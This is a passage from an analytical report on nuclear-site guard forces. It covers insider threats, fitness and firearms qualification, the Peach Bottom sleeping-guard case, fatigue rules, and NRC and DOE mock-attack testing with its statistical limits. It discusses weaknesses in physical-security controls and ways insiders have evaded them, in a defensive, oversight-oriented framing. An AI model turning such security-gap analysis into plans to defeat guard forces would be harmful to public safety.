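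Random assignment makes such plans harder to schedule. Suppose a crew of ten forms five new pairs at random every shift, and one pair guards the vault. Two conspirators on that crew will be at the vault together on one shift in 45, on average. They have a 36% chance of getting at least one such shift in 20, but about a 97% chance over the 150 twelve-hour shifts in a working year. Random assignment won't stop conspirators who are willing to wait, but it does prevent them from telling outside accomplices in advance which night to come, as long as guards learn their posts only when the shift begins and can't swap them.

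Someone outside the patrol should watch the alarms. If the guards who check the vault can also silence its alarm, they can enter it without anyone else knowing. A reactor's second alarm station helps because its operator can question the first operator's decision to dismiss an alarm. Both operators should be able to call for help without the patrol supervisor's permission, because supervisors can be insiders too. In one of RAND's cases, a newly promoted guard captain got his son a job at an armored-car company under a false name, which hid the son's criminal record. The captain then used his rank to get into an armored car where his son was working, and the two robbed it.

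Logs that guards can't change help catch long-running thefts. In a set of 12 conspiracies among insiders, 83% of the crimes took place over an extended period, and accounting or audits exposed four of the conspiracies. The same approach suits a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, which an insider can steal a little at a time. The people who read the logs should not work for the guards' supervisor, and suspects should not be able to follow an investigation into them. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Logs are much less useful against a fast attack, because it may be over before anyone reads them.

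Reports from colleagues can come earlier, but guards have reasons to stay silent. They may not want to get a friend into trouble, or to work alongside someone they wrongly reported. HRP members must report signs of unreliability in each other. They can go to a doctor, a psychologist or the program's management official instead of their supervisor, which helps if the supervisor is the person they are worried about or a friend of that person. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove that person from sensitive duties immediately.

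Under the rule, temporary removal is also not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay or benefits. This makes it easier to report a mere suspicion, which will usually be wrong, judging by the base-rate arithmetic. A temporarily removed guard might still lose overtime pay, so a site that wants more reports could make up the difference.

Managers can also give guards fewer reasons to turn against them. In the computer sabotage study, 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Moving an aging officer to a lower-paid unarmed job could be such an event. Bunn and Sagan recommend recognizing good work, dealing with bosses who bully people, and having complaint procedures that lead to action. Hoffman and colleagues suggest paying guards better and rotating them out of monotonous duties. They also thought that contract guards made the problem more serious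 at nuclear sites, but their data don't compare contract guards with in-house ones.

None of these controls reliably stops an armed guard who starts shooting without warning, and the guard's partner may be the first victim. A site can keep some details of the response plan from officers who don't need them, but officers who know only their own positions will find it harder to adapt if the plan fails. When planners rerun the combat model with one officer missing, they should therefore also run it with that officer as an extra attacker who starts inside the fence and knows where the others will be.

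## Training and qualifying officers and keeping them alert

A loyal guard is of little use if he can't reach his position, shoot accurately, or stay awake until something happens. US rules require regular timed fitness tests and scored shooting tests. Alertness is harder to test because officers will make sure they are awake if they know a supervisor is coming.

### How an officer qualifies at a weapons site

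Part 1046 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force Personnel* (2013), sets the standards for contract guards at DOE sites. It divides officers by how far they may have to move in a fight.

| Grade | Main duties | Running test |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Unarmed work: badges, patrols, escorts, alarms | None |
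| Armed officer, fixed post | Fighting from the post, with no planned response elsewhere | None |
| Armed officer, basic standard | Mobile defense on foot or by vehicle | Half a mile in 4:40, and 40 yards from lying prone in 8.5 seconds |
| Armed officer, advanced standard | Long tactical movement on foot | One mile in 8:30, and 40 yards from prone in 8.0 seconds |
| Special response team | Retaking buildings and recovering stolen material | Same as the advanced standard |

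A recruit for an armed job first needs a doctor's certificate. Corrected vision must be at least 20/25 in one eye and 20/40 in the other, and the recruit must be able to smell smoke and tell red, green and yellow apart. A psychologist also interviews the recruit. Next comes DOE's basic course, which lasted 9 to 16 weeks at the six sites GAO studied, followed by training based on a list of the tasks required at the site's own posts.

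New armed officers must pass the site's hardest running test, even if they will start in a gatehouse. The fixed-post grade is therefore mainly for older officers to move into, rather than an easier way for recruits to join. Officers who want to join the special response team take a further course in team tactics. Supervisors of armed officers must also qualify as armed officers.

Everyone takes refresher training each year. An officer who falls short gets remedial training, and loses the grade if that doesn't work.

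### Why most officers no longer run every year

Armed officers must requalify every year, but most of those in mobile jobs can now do so without taking a running test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *SPO physical readiness qualification standards and procedures*, a doctor uses each officer's medical examination, past running times and twice-yearly fitness assessments to decide whether the officer could reasonably be expected to pass. Each site also picks 10% of its mobile officers at random to take the test. The employer doesn't tell the officers or the doctor who has been selected until the doctor has decided, so the doctor can't be stricter with those who were picked.

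The change followed from the Department of Energy's growing reliance on vehicles, technology and firepower. An officer who arrives in an armored vehicle has less need to run a mile, and one who tears a muscle during the annual test is unavailable for duty. In its 2012 proposal, the department expected exposure to injury from the running tests to fall by 90%, because only a tenth of the officers would run. It also had to comply with disability law, which no longer allowed it to disqualify everyone with a particular medical condition.

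DOE kept the running standards for officers who have to move on foot, which was prudent because attackers may disable the vehicles. But it now relies on a doctor's judgment and tests of a fairly small sample of officers to check that the standards are met. If fewer than 90% of the selected officers pass at the first attempt, everyone in that grade at the site must take the running test for at least a year, until 95% pass.

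Suppose a site has 200 officers in one grade, so 20 run and a third failure triggers full testing.

| Cleared officers who could not pass | Chance of triggering full testing |
|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 7% |
| 30 of 200 | 61% |
| 60 of 200 | 97% |

The sample would almost certainly reveal a force in terrible shape, but it would miss the problem in a force with 30 unfit officers about four times in ten. Some of those 30 could be the officers who have to cross open ground under the response plan.

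Selected officers get up to five attempts within 30 days. Those who fail may take a remedial program of up to 30 days and then try one last time. If they fail that too, they permanently lose the jobs that need that standard, though they can still work at a fixed post if the site has one free. According to PolicyRisk's *Energy Department Wants Rules to Expire Unless You Notice*, DOE's 2026 proposal to add expiration dates to its regulations would make these rules, Part 1046, expire after five years unless the department extends them.

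### Shooting tests at weapons sites and reactors

DOE's armed officers must qualify with their own weapons every six months, in daylight and in reduced light. They get two attempts. An officer who fails both loses the authority to carry a gun or make arrests, takes remedial training, and gets two more attempts before losing armed status.

Allowing four attempts makes it easy for a poor shot to qualify. An officer with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would keep his gun in about 94% of qualification periods, even if remedial training didn't help. DOE also removes anyone who needs remedial training with the same weapon three times in a row, but this officer would have only a 1.6% chance of that in any given run of three periods.

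Some weapons, including those that need a crew, are assigned to a post instead of an officer. For these, DOE requires only a pass-or-fail demonstration that the officer or crew can load, fire and clear the weapon safely and accurately within a time limit. The targets don't have to be scored, and officers may use a simulator for later demonstrations. This saves ammunition and range time, but it provides less evidence of how well officers can use some of the most powerful weapons on the site.

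Appendix B to Part 73, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the rules for security officers at reactors. Armed officers must be at least 21, have a high school diploma or pass an equivalent exam, and have no felony conviction that reflects on their reliability. They must score at least 80% on a written exam, which they retake every year, and show in a hands-on test that they can do each task. Anyone with a role in defending the plant also needs at least 40 hours of on-the-job training in skills such as moving under cover, using backup communications and identifying the equipment attackers would try to destroy.

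| | DOE armed officer | Reactor armed officer |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons qualification | Every six months | Every year |
| Longest permitted gap | About 7 months | About 18 months |
| Minimum score | Set by each DOE-approved course | 70% with handgun or shotgun, 80% with rifle or machine gun, 80% on a tactical course |
| Light | Day and reduced light | Separate day and night courses |
| Fitness test | National running times for mobile officers | Designed by the company and approved by the NRC |

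Officers' annual shooting tests can be as much as 18 months apart, because a company may hold one up to three months early and the next up to three months late. Reactor officers must also go to the range about every four months, so they still shoot between tests. They also take part in a tactical drill every quarter and a mock attack every year.

There is a good argument for letting each company design its own fitness test. Climbing a tower in body armor may be more relevant to a particular plant than running a mile on a track, and the rule requires the test to simulate the site's conditions. But outsiders then can't compare one plant's officers with another's, and the company has a reason to prefer a test its existing staff can pass.

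The NRC's *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2009) describes one acceptable way to decide what to teach, which is to list the tasks in each job, have people who do the job rate them, and train officers on those that are both difficult and important. The NRC issued a draft revision of this guide in June 2026, along with one on fatigue.

### What a range score predicts

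A failing score in firearms qualification is more informative than a passing one, because an officer who can't hit a still target in good light, with nobody shooting back, will probably not do better in a gunfight. Qualification also shows that officers can reload, clear a jammed weapon and avoid shooting each other, which matters on a site where they carry guns every day.

A pass on the range is only limited evidence of who would win a fight. In a fight, targets move, hide and return fire, and the officer may be out of breath, wearing a gas mask or unsure whether someone is a colleague. Police officers generally hit much less often in real shootings than on the range. Using an 80% rifle score as an 80% chance of hitting an attacker in a combat model would therefore be a mistake.

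The score also does not measure whether an officer will shoot at all, or whether he will be in the right place when he does. In the earlier combat-model example, three officers who opened fire alone were very likely to lose, and waiting for the others might have helped them more than better marksmanship.

The tactical course required at reactors comes closer to a real attack, because it has to reflect the lighting, height and fields of fire at the site. A trainer could go further by having officers run to a real firing position, answer a radio call, pick out the attackers among several figures and then shoot against the clock. The time to the first hit would be more useful to a planner than the total score. Even this would not reproduce the fear of being shot, which nobody can ethically test.

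More training also takes officers away from their posts. If the site doesn't hire extra people to cover those hours, officers have to work overtime, which can leave them more tired even though they are better trained.

### The warning about Peach Bottom

In March 2007, a former security manager for the Wackenhut Corporation wrote to the NRC's inspectors at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power plant in York County, Pennsylvania. Exelon owned the plant, and Wackenhut supplied its guards. *Security / Sleeping Guards*, a timeline from the local watchdog group TMIA, names the former manager as John Jasinski.

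According to a later account by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, Jasinski wrote in the letter that officers were exhausted from overtime and twelve-hour shifts and were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer. They woke for radio checks and went back to sleep, and colleagues roused anyone who might miss a call. He warned that night inspections and staff surveys had failed because officers were afraid to speak. He suggested hidden observation instead, including cameras in the guard towers and the "ready room", where officers who weren't on post could read, eat and relax as long as they remained ready to respond.

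Staff at the NRC's regional office had reasons to doubt Jasinski. Investigators had not substantiated earlier complaints about fatigue and sleeping at the plant, and his letter gave no names or dates. One engineer also thought the letter was contradictory because it said both that colleagues had seen officers asleep in the towers and that officers there could lie out of sight. Jasinski had asked the NRC not to contact him, so nobody called to clear this up. He later told the inspector general that he would have supplied names if someone had called.

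On April 30 the regional office passed the complaint to Exelon but left out its two most useful details, that officers were waking each other for radio checks and the suggestion that someone watch the ready room. That day, NRC inspectors began a routine five-day security inspection at Peach Bottom, but nobody asked them to look for sleeping guards.

Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine officers, but none of the officers came from the team that later appeared on video. They concentrated on the towers because the NRC's letter had mentioned towers, and they never visited the ready room. On May 30 Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the complaint and described its existing measures for keeping officers awake.

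| Measure Exelon described | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Random radio checks | Colleagues could wake a sleeping officer in time to answer |
| Standing and walking for 2 to 3 minutes about every 15 minutes | The NRC did not ask how anyone enforced it |
| At least two supervisor visits to each fixed post per shift | Officers in the towers had warning of a visit |
| Random observation of the towers | NRC staff believed that the towers' design made this generally impossible |

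Exelon also pointed out that average working hours were below the NRC's limits, but an average can be low even when some officers work very long hours. If two officers in a group of ten work 72 hours a week and the other eight work 42, the group averages 48.

An NRC inspector doubted that supervisors' visits would catch anyone and telephoned the plant to ask about the radio checks. He was satisfied with the answer, and the regional office closed the case in August as unsubstantiated.

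### The videos and what followed

Meanwhile, one of Peach Bottom's guards had filmed inattentive officers in the ready room on four occasions between March and August 2007. The videos showed ten officers from the same team, on both day and night shifts. A reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, called the NRC on September 10, and NRC staff saw the recording ten days later. The recording aired on national television.

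The NRC then quickly had its resident inspectors begin frequent unannounced checks and sent a special inspection team. Exelon dismissed Wackenhut within days of the NRC announcing the inspection, the Associated Press reported, and later used its own guards.

The NRC inspectors confirmed that officers at Peach Bottom had been inattentive. They found that a locked door to the ready room prevented supervisors from making surprise visits and that a file cabinet blocked the view from outside. Exelon had not recognized how sitting there for part of a twelve-hour shift might affect officers. Kilbride (2007), a Wackenhut lawyer, told Wackenhut managers in *NRC AIT Exit Briefing at Peach Bottom Nuclear* that the NRC had also faulted supervisors for failing to correct the behavior.

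None of the ten officers admitted to being inattentive or to seeing another officer inattentive, according to TMIA (2007). The inspectors had already seen the inattention on video. Fox News' *Sleeping guards lead to 65G fine for nuclear plant operator* reported that the NRC later proposed a $65,000 fine against Exelon and concluded that several guards had been "deliberately inattentive". Exelon agreed to pay. The fine was less than the annual cost of one guard at the illustrative $120,000 used earlier, so it probably mattered less to the company than the publicity did.

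The officers in the video were sleeping in a ready room, not at guard posts. This is less serious than leaving posts unwatched, but officers in a ready room are part of the response to an attack. If a sleeping officer takes an extra 30 seconds to wake, understand the alarm and pick up his rifle, the delay exceeds the 18-second average margin that the guards had in Sandia's original sabotage exercise.

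### Could the NRC have found out earlier?

"The NRC missed it and the plant missed it," NRC chairman Dale Klein said of the sleeping guards, according to the Daily Record/Sunday News' *Agency missed sleeping guards* (2008).

The NRC's own review, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), was less critical of the staff. It concluded that the regional office had mostly followed its procedures but should have more thoroughly examined Exelon's answer about whether managers knew of the sleeping and failed to act. The reviewers doubted that a better inquiry would have changed the outcome. They also noted that none of the NRC's security inspection procedures gave specific guidance on spotting inattentive officers, and that towers and ready rooms might require unusual inspection methods.

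The inspector general was more critical. Under NRC guidance, staff should not refer complaints about a company's management to that company, and two of Jasinski's three complaints were about management. The regional office had also found no immediate concern in the detailed letter in March, but considered a similar warning in September potentially significant, even though it came by telephone from a reporter who at first gave almost no details. The obvious difference is that the reporter had a video. POGO, which had asked for the investigation, said it was a conflict of interest to let a plant's owner investigate its own management failures.

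Regional managers argued that more interviews would have achieved nothing, since the officers denied everything even after the broadcast. They were probably right, but Jasinski had warned them that interviews would fail and told them where to put a camera. An inspector who asked to see the ready room in April would at least have found that the door was locked and a file cabinet stood in front of the window.

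CBS News reported that NRC investigators had substantiated similar claims about Wackenhut guards at another plant, Turkey Point in Florida, where some officers acted as lookouts for sleeping colleagues. The NRC (2008) told two senators that it had issued a bulletin and would use the information it gathered to decide what else to do.

### Why these posts put people to sleep

Guards at a nuclear plant wait for an attack that will probably never come. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied a milder version of this problem in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force was worried about radar operators missing signals. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. In later experiments, people who searched images for a hidden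 object missed a larger share of the objects when objects were rare.

Mackworth's volunteers were awake and trying, and they saw several signals an hour, whereas a tower officer may go a whole career without seeing an attacker. The comparison isn't exact, because a guard has sensors to help him and can move around. Still, it suggests that an officer's attention may fade long before he falls asleep, and that telling him to concentrate won't help much.

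Long shifts make it harder to stay awake, especially at night, when the body expects to sleep. Officers in a ready room are also warm, seated and have nothing urgent to do. Colleagues may not report a friend who sleeps on duty, because he could lose his job and because anyone who has covered for a colleague before has something to hide too. Radio checks are little help once a whole team is taking turns to nap, since they mainly test whether the lookout is awake.

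### Limits on working hours

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations limits the working hours of reactor guards. The NRC published the present limits in 2008, after Peach Bottom.

| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | 72 hours of work |
| Between shifts | At least 10 hours off, or 8 during some schedule changes |
| Any 9 days | At least one break of 34 hours |
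| Longer periods | A minimum average number of days off, or an average of no more than 54 hours a week over up to six weeks |

Companies can waive some limits in narrow circumstances, and different rules on days off apply during events such as plant shutdowns for maintenance.

POGO had found officers regularly working as many as six twelve-hour days a week, according to a statement on the website of NIRS, an antinuclear group. Six such shifts total 72 hours, which is still the most an officer may work in one week. The 54-hour average prevents him from doing so every week, but he could alternate between weeks of six shifts and three. The limits prevent the worst exhaustion, but they can't guarantee that officers are rested, because one with a second job or a new baby may not sleep when he gets home.

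In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an exception with alternative limits for "sequestration events", presumably emergencies that require staff to stay at the plant. It also proposed to stop requiring annual reports on how companies manage fatigue. The exception seems reasonable, since a hurricane may keep a relief crew from reaching the plant. Ending the reports would reduce paperwork but make it harder for outsiders to see which plants depend on overtime.

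Inspectors will also have less time. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the changes would cut baseline inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and retire the separate procedures for security training and fitness for duty. The NRC says its inspectors will still sample both areas. They could do this well in fewer hours if they spent some of that time in ready rooms at 4 a.m.

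### Keeping officers awake and noticing when they aren't

Surprise matters more than the number of checks. Suppose an officer sleeps for 12 minutes of every hour. A supervisor who arrives unannounced twice a shift has a 36% chance of catching him during that shift, and about an 83% chance over four shifts. If a locked door or a radio call from a friend gives him a minute's warning, the chance is close to zero however often the supervisor comes. To prevent such warnings, a site can remove the lock, put a window or camera in the ready room, and let supervisors look into towers remotely.

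It can also make the work less monotonous. Officers can rotate between screens, patrols and towers every hour or two, so that nobody watches one view all night. Managers can set off test alarms at unpredictable times and have someone walk through a camera's view, then record how long officers take to respond. These tests give officers something to find, which Mackworth's results suggest they need, and measure attention directly. They have to be infrequent enough that officers don't assume every alarm is a drill.

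Under any schedule, some officers will sometimes be too tired to work safely, and they need to be able to say so without losing pay. That works only if somebody can take over. Staffing an extra relief post around the clock is expensive. Short naps in a supervised room, with another officer covering, would cost much less, and the supervisor would know who is asleep and for how long.

A good supervisor can often spot trouble before anyone records it on video. The most useful record is each officer's own hours, including swapped shifts, because group averages hide the people working the most overtime. Slow replies to radio calls between 3 and 5 a.m. and furniture moved in front of a window are also warning signs.

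An absence of fatigue reports should also worry a supervisor. Exelon was reassured because its records showed no problem with fatigue and no one it interviewed had seen a colleague asleep. But officers who were afraid to speak up would have produced the same evidence as officers who were well rested. If a force on twelve-hour night shifts goes a year without a report of tiredness, the supervisor should check whether officers can report it to someone who doesn't set their schedule or decide whether they keep their jobs.

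## Testing the force with mock attacks

Fit, well-trained and alert officers can still lose because a radio fails or two of them run to the same window. Finding such problems requires testing the whole force at its own site. The most realistic tests are expensive and rare, so sites combine them with cheaper ones.

### From alarm checks to mock attacks

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
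|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm response check | Someone sets off a sensor and a supervisor times the response | Whether the alarm works and how quickly officers arrive | The fight |
| Limited-scope test | Officers do one task, such as searching a car that hides a dummy weapon | Whether they can do that task | How the tasks fit together |
| Tabletop drill | Players move pieces around a map or model of the site | Gaps in the plan, such as a door nobody covers | Whether officers can carry out the plan in time |
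| Computer simulation | Software runs the same attack many times with varied luck | Which routes and assumptions matter most | Mistakes in the assumptions |
| Force-on-force exercise | A trained team attacks the real site with simulated weapons | Whether people, equipment and plan work together | Real gunfire, and every route the team didn't take |

Small tests give much better statistics than full mock attacks because a site can run many more of them. No site could stage 30 full mock attacks a year, but it could time 30 alarm responses. If those times vary as much as in Sandia's sabotage exercise, with a standard deviation of 44 seconds, the site would know its average response time to within about 16 seconds. But response times don't show who would win the fight, and a small test finds only the faults its designers thought to look for. Full mock attacks can reveal problems that timing responses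 would miss. In a background paper of February 2026, NRC staff say that watching mock attacks led them to advise plants on how officers should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

### How an NRC exercise works

*Security evaluations* (U.S. Code, 2014), section 2210d of Title 42, requires the NRC to evaluate guard forces at least once every three years at the sites it selects. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Congress added the section in 2005. Before September 2001, each plant had a mock attack about once every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

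In NRC inspections through 2025, the plant knew the date in advance, partly for safety and partly because it needed two sets of guards, one for the exercise and one to protect the plant during it.

Inspectors spent a first week at the plant touring it, noting the number and positions of the defenders, and running tabletop drills on a model of the site. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. Each scenario had a target set that the guards had to protect.

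The mock attackers turned each scenario into a detailed plan. After the inspectors approved it, the plant's staff received a copy because they had to prepare instructions for the controllers. Controllers follow both sides, apply the rules and announce simulated events such as an explosion. The attackers rehearsed during the two weeks before the exercise. The plant could object that part of a scenario was unrealistic or went beyond the design basis threat.

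In the second week at the plant, the attackers tried to reach the equipment and pretend to destroy it. Both sides carried guns that fire blanks and a laser beam, and sensors on each player registered hits. There were normally two exercises per inspection, and NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes four possible results:

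| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved plan and protected the target set |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers destroyed part of it first |
| Ineffective | The plan failed, and the attackers destroyed the whole target set |
| Indeterminate | Something skewed the exercise so badly that inspectors could not judge it |

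An exercise could be indeterminate even if the guards won, for example if they stopped the attackers with a tactic that was in neither their plan nor their training. The exercise tests the plan, and although improvising is useful in a real fight, the next shift might not think of the same tactic.

Afterwards, the plant's managers reviewed the exercise and recorded the faults they had to correct. If a weakness could not wait for a permanent repair, the plant had to compensate for it in the meantime, for example with extra armed personnel (Alissa Tabirian, *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*, 2016).

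### How DOE tests its own sites

The Department of Energy's Office of Enterprise Assessments tests the guards at nuclear weapons sites. It is part of the same department but separate from the program that runs the sites.

When the two agencies compared methods, NRC staff found that DOE inspectors pick a scenario from a catalog specific to the site. The site's vulnerability analysts write the catalog, and the federal official responsible for security there approves it. DOE also scores each scenario for difficulty and sets a maximum, so that a test doesn't combine every tactic the attackers might use.

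A catalog of scenarios makes tests more consistent and lets a site repeat a scenario after repairs to check that they worked. But if the people who write the catalog missed a weakness in the defenses, they may also leave it out of the scenarios. Guards can also learn the catalog over the years, which would improve their results without preparing them for other attacks. DOE publishes few results, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

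### Results at reactors

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47%) could not stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Plant operators had known the tests were coming and had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman says the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the program, and the NRC did so that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. The NRC restored the program after dissenting staff took their concerns to the press.

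Recent results are much better. In 2025, the NRC carried out 17 inspections at power plants and one at a factory that handles weapons-usable uranium. It planned 36 exercises and held 33, after bad weather canceled two and the government shutdown canceled another. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The annual number of ineffective exercises has stayed low since 2018:

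| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The NRC's count averages one failure a year. Lyman estimates that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. If the NRC inspects about 20 sites a year, one failure is about 5%, the low end of his range.

The improvement is probably real, because plants now face a tougher reference attacker than in the 1990s and still lose far less often. Some of it may come from practice with the test, since plants have been through seven three-year cycles in the same general format. Comparing the older figure of 47% with the newer 2 in 33 would exaggerate the change, because the first is a share of plants and the second is a share of exercises. If the two failures in 2025 were at different sites, 2 of the 18 sites failed, or 11%.

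The NRC's color codes can also mislead readers. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "Green" finding, which means very low security significance. Mock attackers can therefore destroy everything they need to cause a meltdown, and the public record will show only a Green finding. According to Tabirian, all 26 findings from the 2015 mock attacks were Green, so readers can't tell from the colors whether any plant lost. The Congressional Research Service provides more useful information for 2012, reporting that attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set in one exercise out of 23 inspections.

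The NRC puts the details of each finding in a nonpublic part of its report to Congress. This is reasonable for unfixed weaknesses, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the same few plants keep failing.

### How an exercise can mislead

Advance notice favors the guards. They know that an attack is coming that week, and managers may be able to choose who works the participating shift. An exercise on a known date is therefore a poor test for the problem at Peach Bottom, where guards slept on ordinary shifts.

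Other features of mock attacks favor the attackers. They can run across open ground knowing that nobody will kill them, while safety rules may stop a guard from climbing a ladder at full speed. Some tactics are hard to simulate fairly. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) cites narrow passages through a security boundary, where simulated fights have often been unrealistic. Pauses can also help either side by giving players time to think.

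An exercise may also end too soon to teach much. If the guards at the first firing position hit every attacker within a minute, the plant gets a good result without testing the rest of the force. Nobody learns, for example, whether officers on the far side of the site could have arrived in time.

### Leaked tests at Y-12

Guards can also cheat in these tests. In June 2003, the Y-12 weapons plant tested its guards against several attack scenarios. DOE's Inspector General found that two guards had seen computer simulations of the scenarios shortly beforehand, and concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

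Guards have a large advantage if they know the attackers' route in advance. In the earlier combat-model example, the guards would almost certainly have lost because only three of them could open fire at first. Officers who knew which wall the attackers would cross could drift toward it before the alarm. The exercise would then be recorded as a win for the guards, and planners might use that result to justify a smaller force.

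The test paper that turned up in a patrol vehicle at Y-12 in 2012 was for a test of the guards' knowledge, not a mock attack. The leak is still worrying, because the paper reached the people it was meant to test even though the plant was under more scrutiny than it had been for years.

Some people at a site must know the plan in advance because controllers have to keep players away from live equipment and make sure nobody carries real ammunition. The NRC's practice of giving plants the attackers' full plan creates the same risk as at Y-12, that guards will learn the plan before the test. Inspectors could reduce this risk by preparing four scenarios and drawing one at random on the day. A guard who had learned about one of the four would have a 75% chance of preparing for the wrong attack. This takes more planning time, but inspectors can keep the unused scenarios for later tests.

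### Who plays the attackers

Mock attackers need to be motivated to win. After the NRC redesigned its program in 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group, arranged for Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at Peach Bottom and many other reactors, so its attackers could embarrass the company by beating its guards.

The NRC replies that it requires a clear separation between the mock attackers and the plants' guards, trains the attackers to its own standards, and has military advisers judge their performance independently. Those safeguards would probably expose an unfit or badly prepared team, but an attacker who is slightly slow to return fire is harder to spot.

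Before 2004, according to the NRC, plants often drew the mock attackers from their own guards, other companies' guards and state police tactical teams, and the quality varied. But Lyman says the NRC provided the attackers. If the NRC is right, plants lost nearly half of the early tests even though some of the attackers may have been their own guards.

The conflict of interest remains, though in a different form. NRC staff say that NEI now manages one of the two attack teams for reactors, and two reactor owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. A company may also set up its own team if the NRC approves it. In July 2025, NEI asked the NRC to abolish the program that uses these teams. The attackers still win sometimes, so they aren't simply letting the guards beat them. But the NRC could remove the doubt by hiring a team directly.

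### How little three wins prove

A force that wins all three of its mock attacks may be excellent, but a force that loses 63% of its fights would also win three in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, three straight wins are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 63%. For *n* straight wins, the highest compatible failure rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

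| Straight wins | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

With two exercises every three years, a plant would have to go more than 40 years without losing one to show that it loses less than 10% of the time, and nearly all the officers from the first exercises would have retired by then.

Combining results from many plants gives a better estimate of the average failure rate, but that average could hide some very weak plants. The two failures in 33 exercises in 2025 are compatible with an average failure rate of about 1% to 20%. If 50 plants failed 2% of their exercises and five failed half of theirs, the average would be about 6%, the same as in 2025, and one year's results would not be enough to identify the five.

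A claim that a force is effective therefore needs other support. The site can test its sensors and time its officers dozens of times, including on nights and weekends and when no inspectors are there. It can use those measurements to calculate which routes give guards the least time to respond, then attack along those routes in exercises. If a combat model predicted an easy win and the guards barely won, the planner should find out why before relying on the model for untested routes.

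Controllers can also record how close the attackers came. A force that stops them five seconds before they reach the last pump wins, as does one that stops them at the fence, but it has almost no margin for a problem such as a jammed door. Maintenance records also matter, because a site that repairs its cameras only for inspection week has tested defenses it usually doesn't have.

After failing a mock attack, the site should make repairs and then repeat the same attack. A single win shows that the repair can work, though not that it always will. The site should then try a different attack, in case the repair weakened another part of the defense.

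### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has cut the number of exercises it runs and plans to stop running them after 2028.

| Period | NRC-run exercises per three-year cycle | Company-run exercises that the NRC observes |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2014 | 3 | None as part of this inspection program |
| About 2014 to 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 to 2028 | 1 | 1, with closer observation |
| From 2029 | 0 | 1 |

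The commissioners approved the cut from two exercises to one in May 2024, before the May 2025 executive order that told the NRC to reduce burdens on reactor owners. The cut took effect on January 1, 2026. A month later, the NRC's staff asked to go back to two exercises in a single visit and to stop observing the company's own exercises. They argued that one exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack, and that inspectors would have to return if something went wrong. Some in the industry called this a step backwards that would increase oversight.

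The staff were right that the second exercise matters. If a force would lose 30% of its fights, two independent exercises have a 51% chance of exposing at least one loss, compared with 30% for one exercise. The observed company exercise can make up some of the difference, but only if it is as hard to win as the one it replaces.

In early April 2026 the commissioners kept the single exercise. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum recording the decision, says that after the current cycle the NRC should switch to observing one exercise run by the company. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how to make this change. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option.

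The commissioners also let companies write the scenarios. The NRC still chooses the target, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and it must approve the finished scenario. Jeremy Groom, acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that this would make exercises more realistic because companies know their plants better than the NRC does. Companies do know the physical layout better, but they also know which attacks they would struggle to stop, and they have a reason to leave those out.

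The staff also plan to adopt a version of DOE's difficulty score that the industry is drafting, and to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate. Inspectors would look for weaknesses against those tactics in other ways. The staff acknowledge that people may conclude that exercises no longer test the whole design basis threat.

The staff estimated that a mock-attack inspection with two exercises would take 144 to 208 hours of inspectors' time instead of 393, and dropping one exercise would save about 32 more.

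The staff also propose dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". A lost exercise would no longer be a violation in itself, though the company would still have to correct the faults it revealed. Groom says the labels made both sides care too much about winning. He may be right, since a company that fears a bad grade will argue about the scenario instead of learning from it. But the staff note that the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes, so the public might no longer learn how many exercises were failed. The NRC could drop the grades and still publish how many times the attackers destroyed a complete target set.

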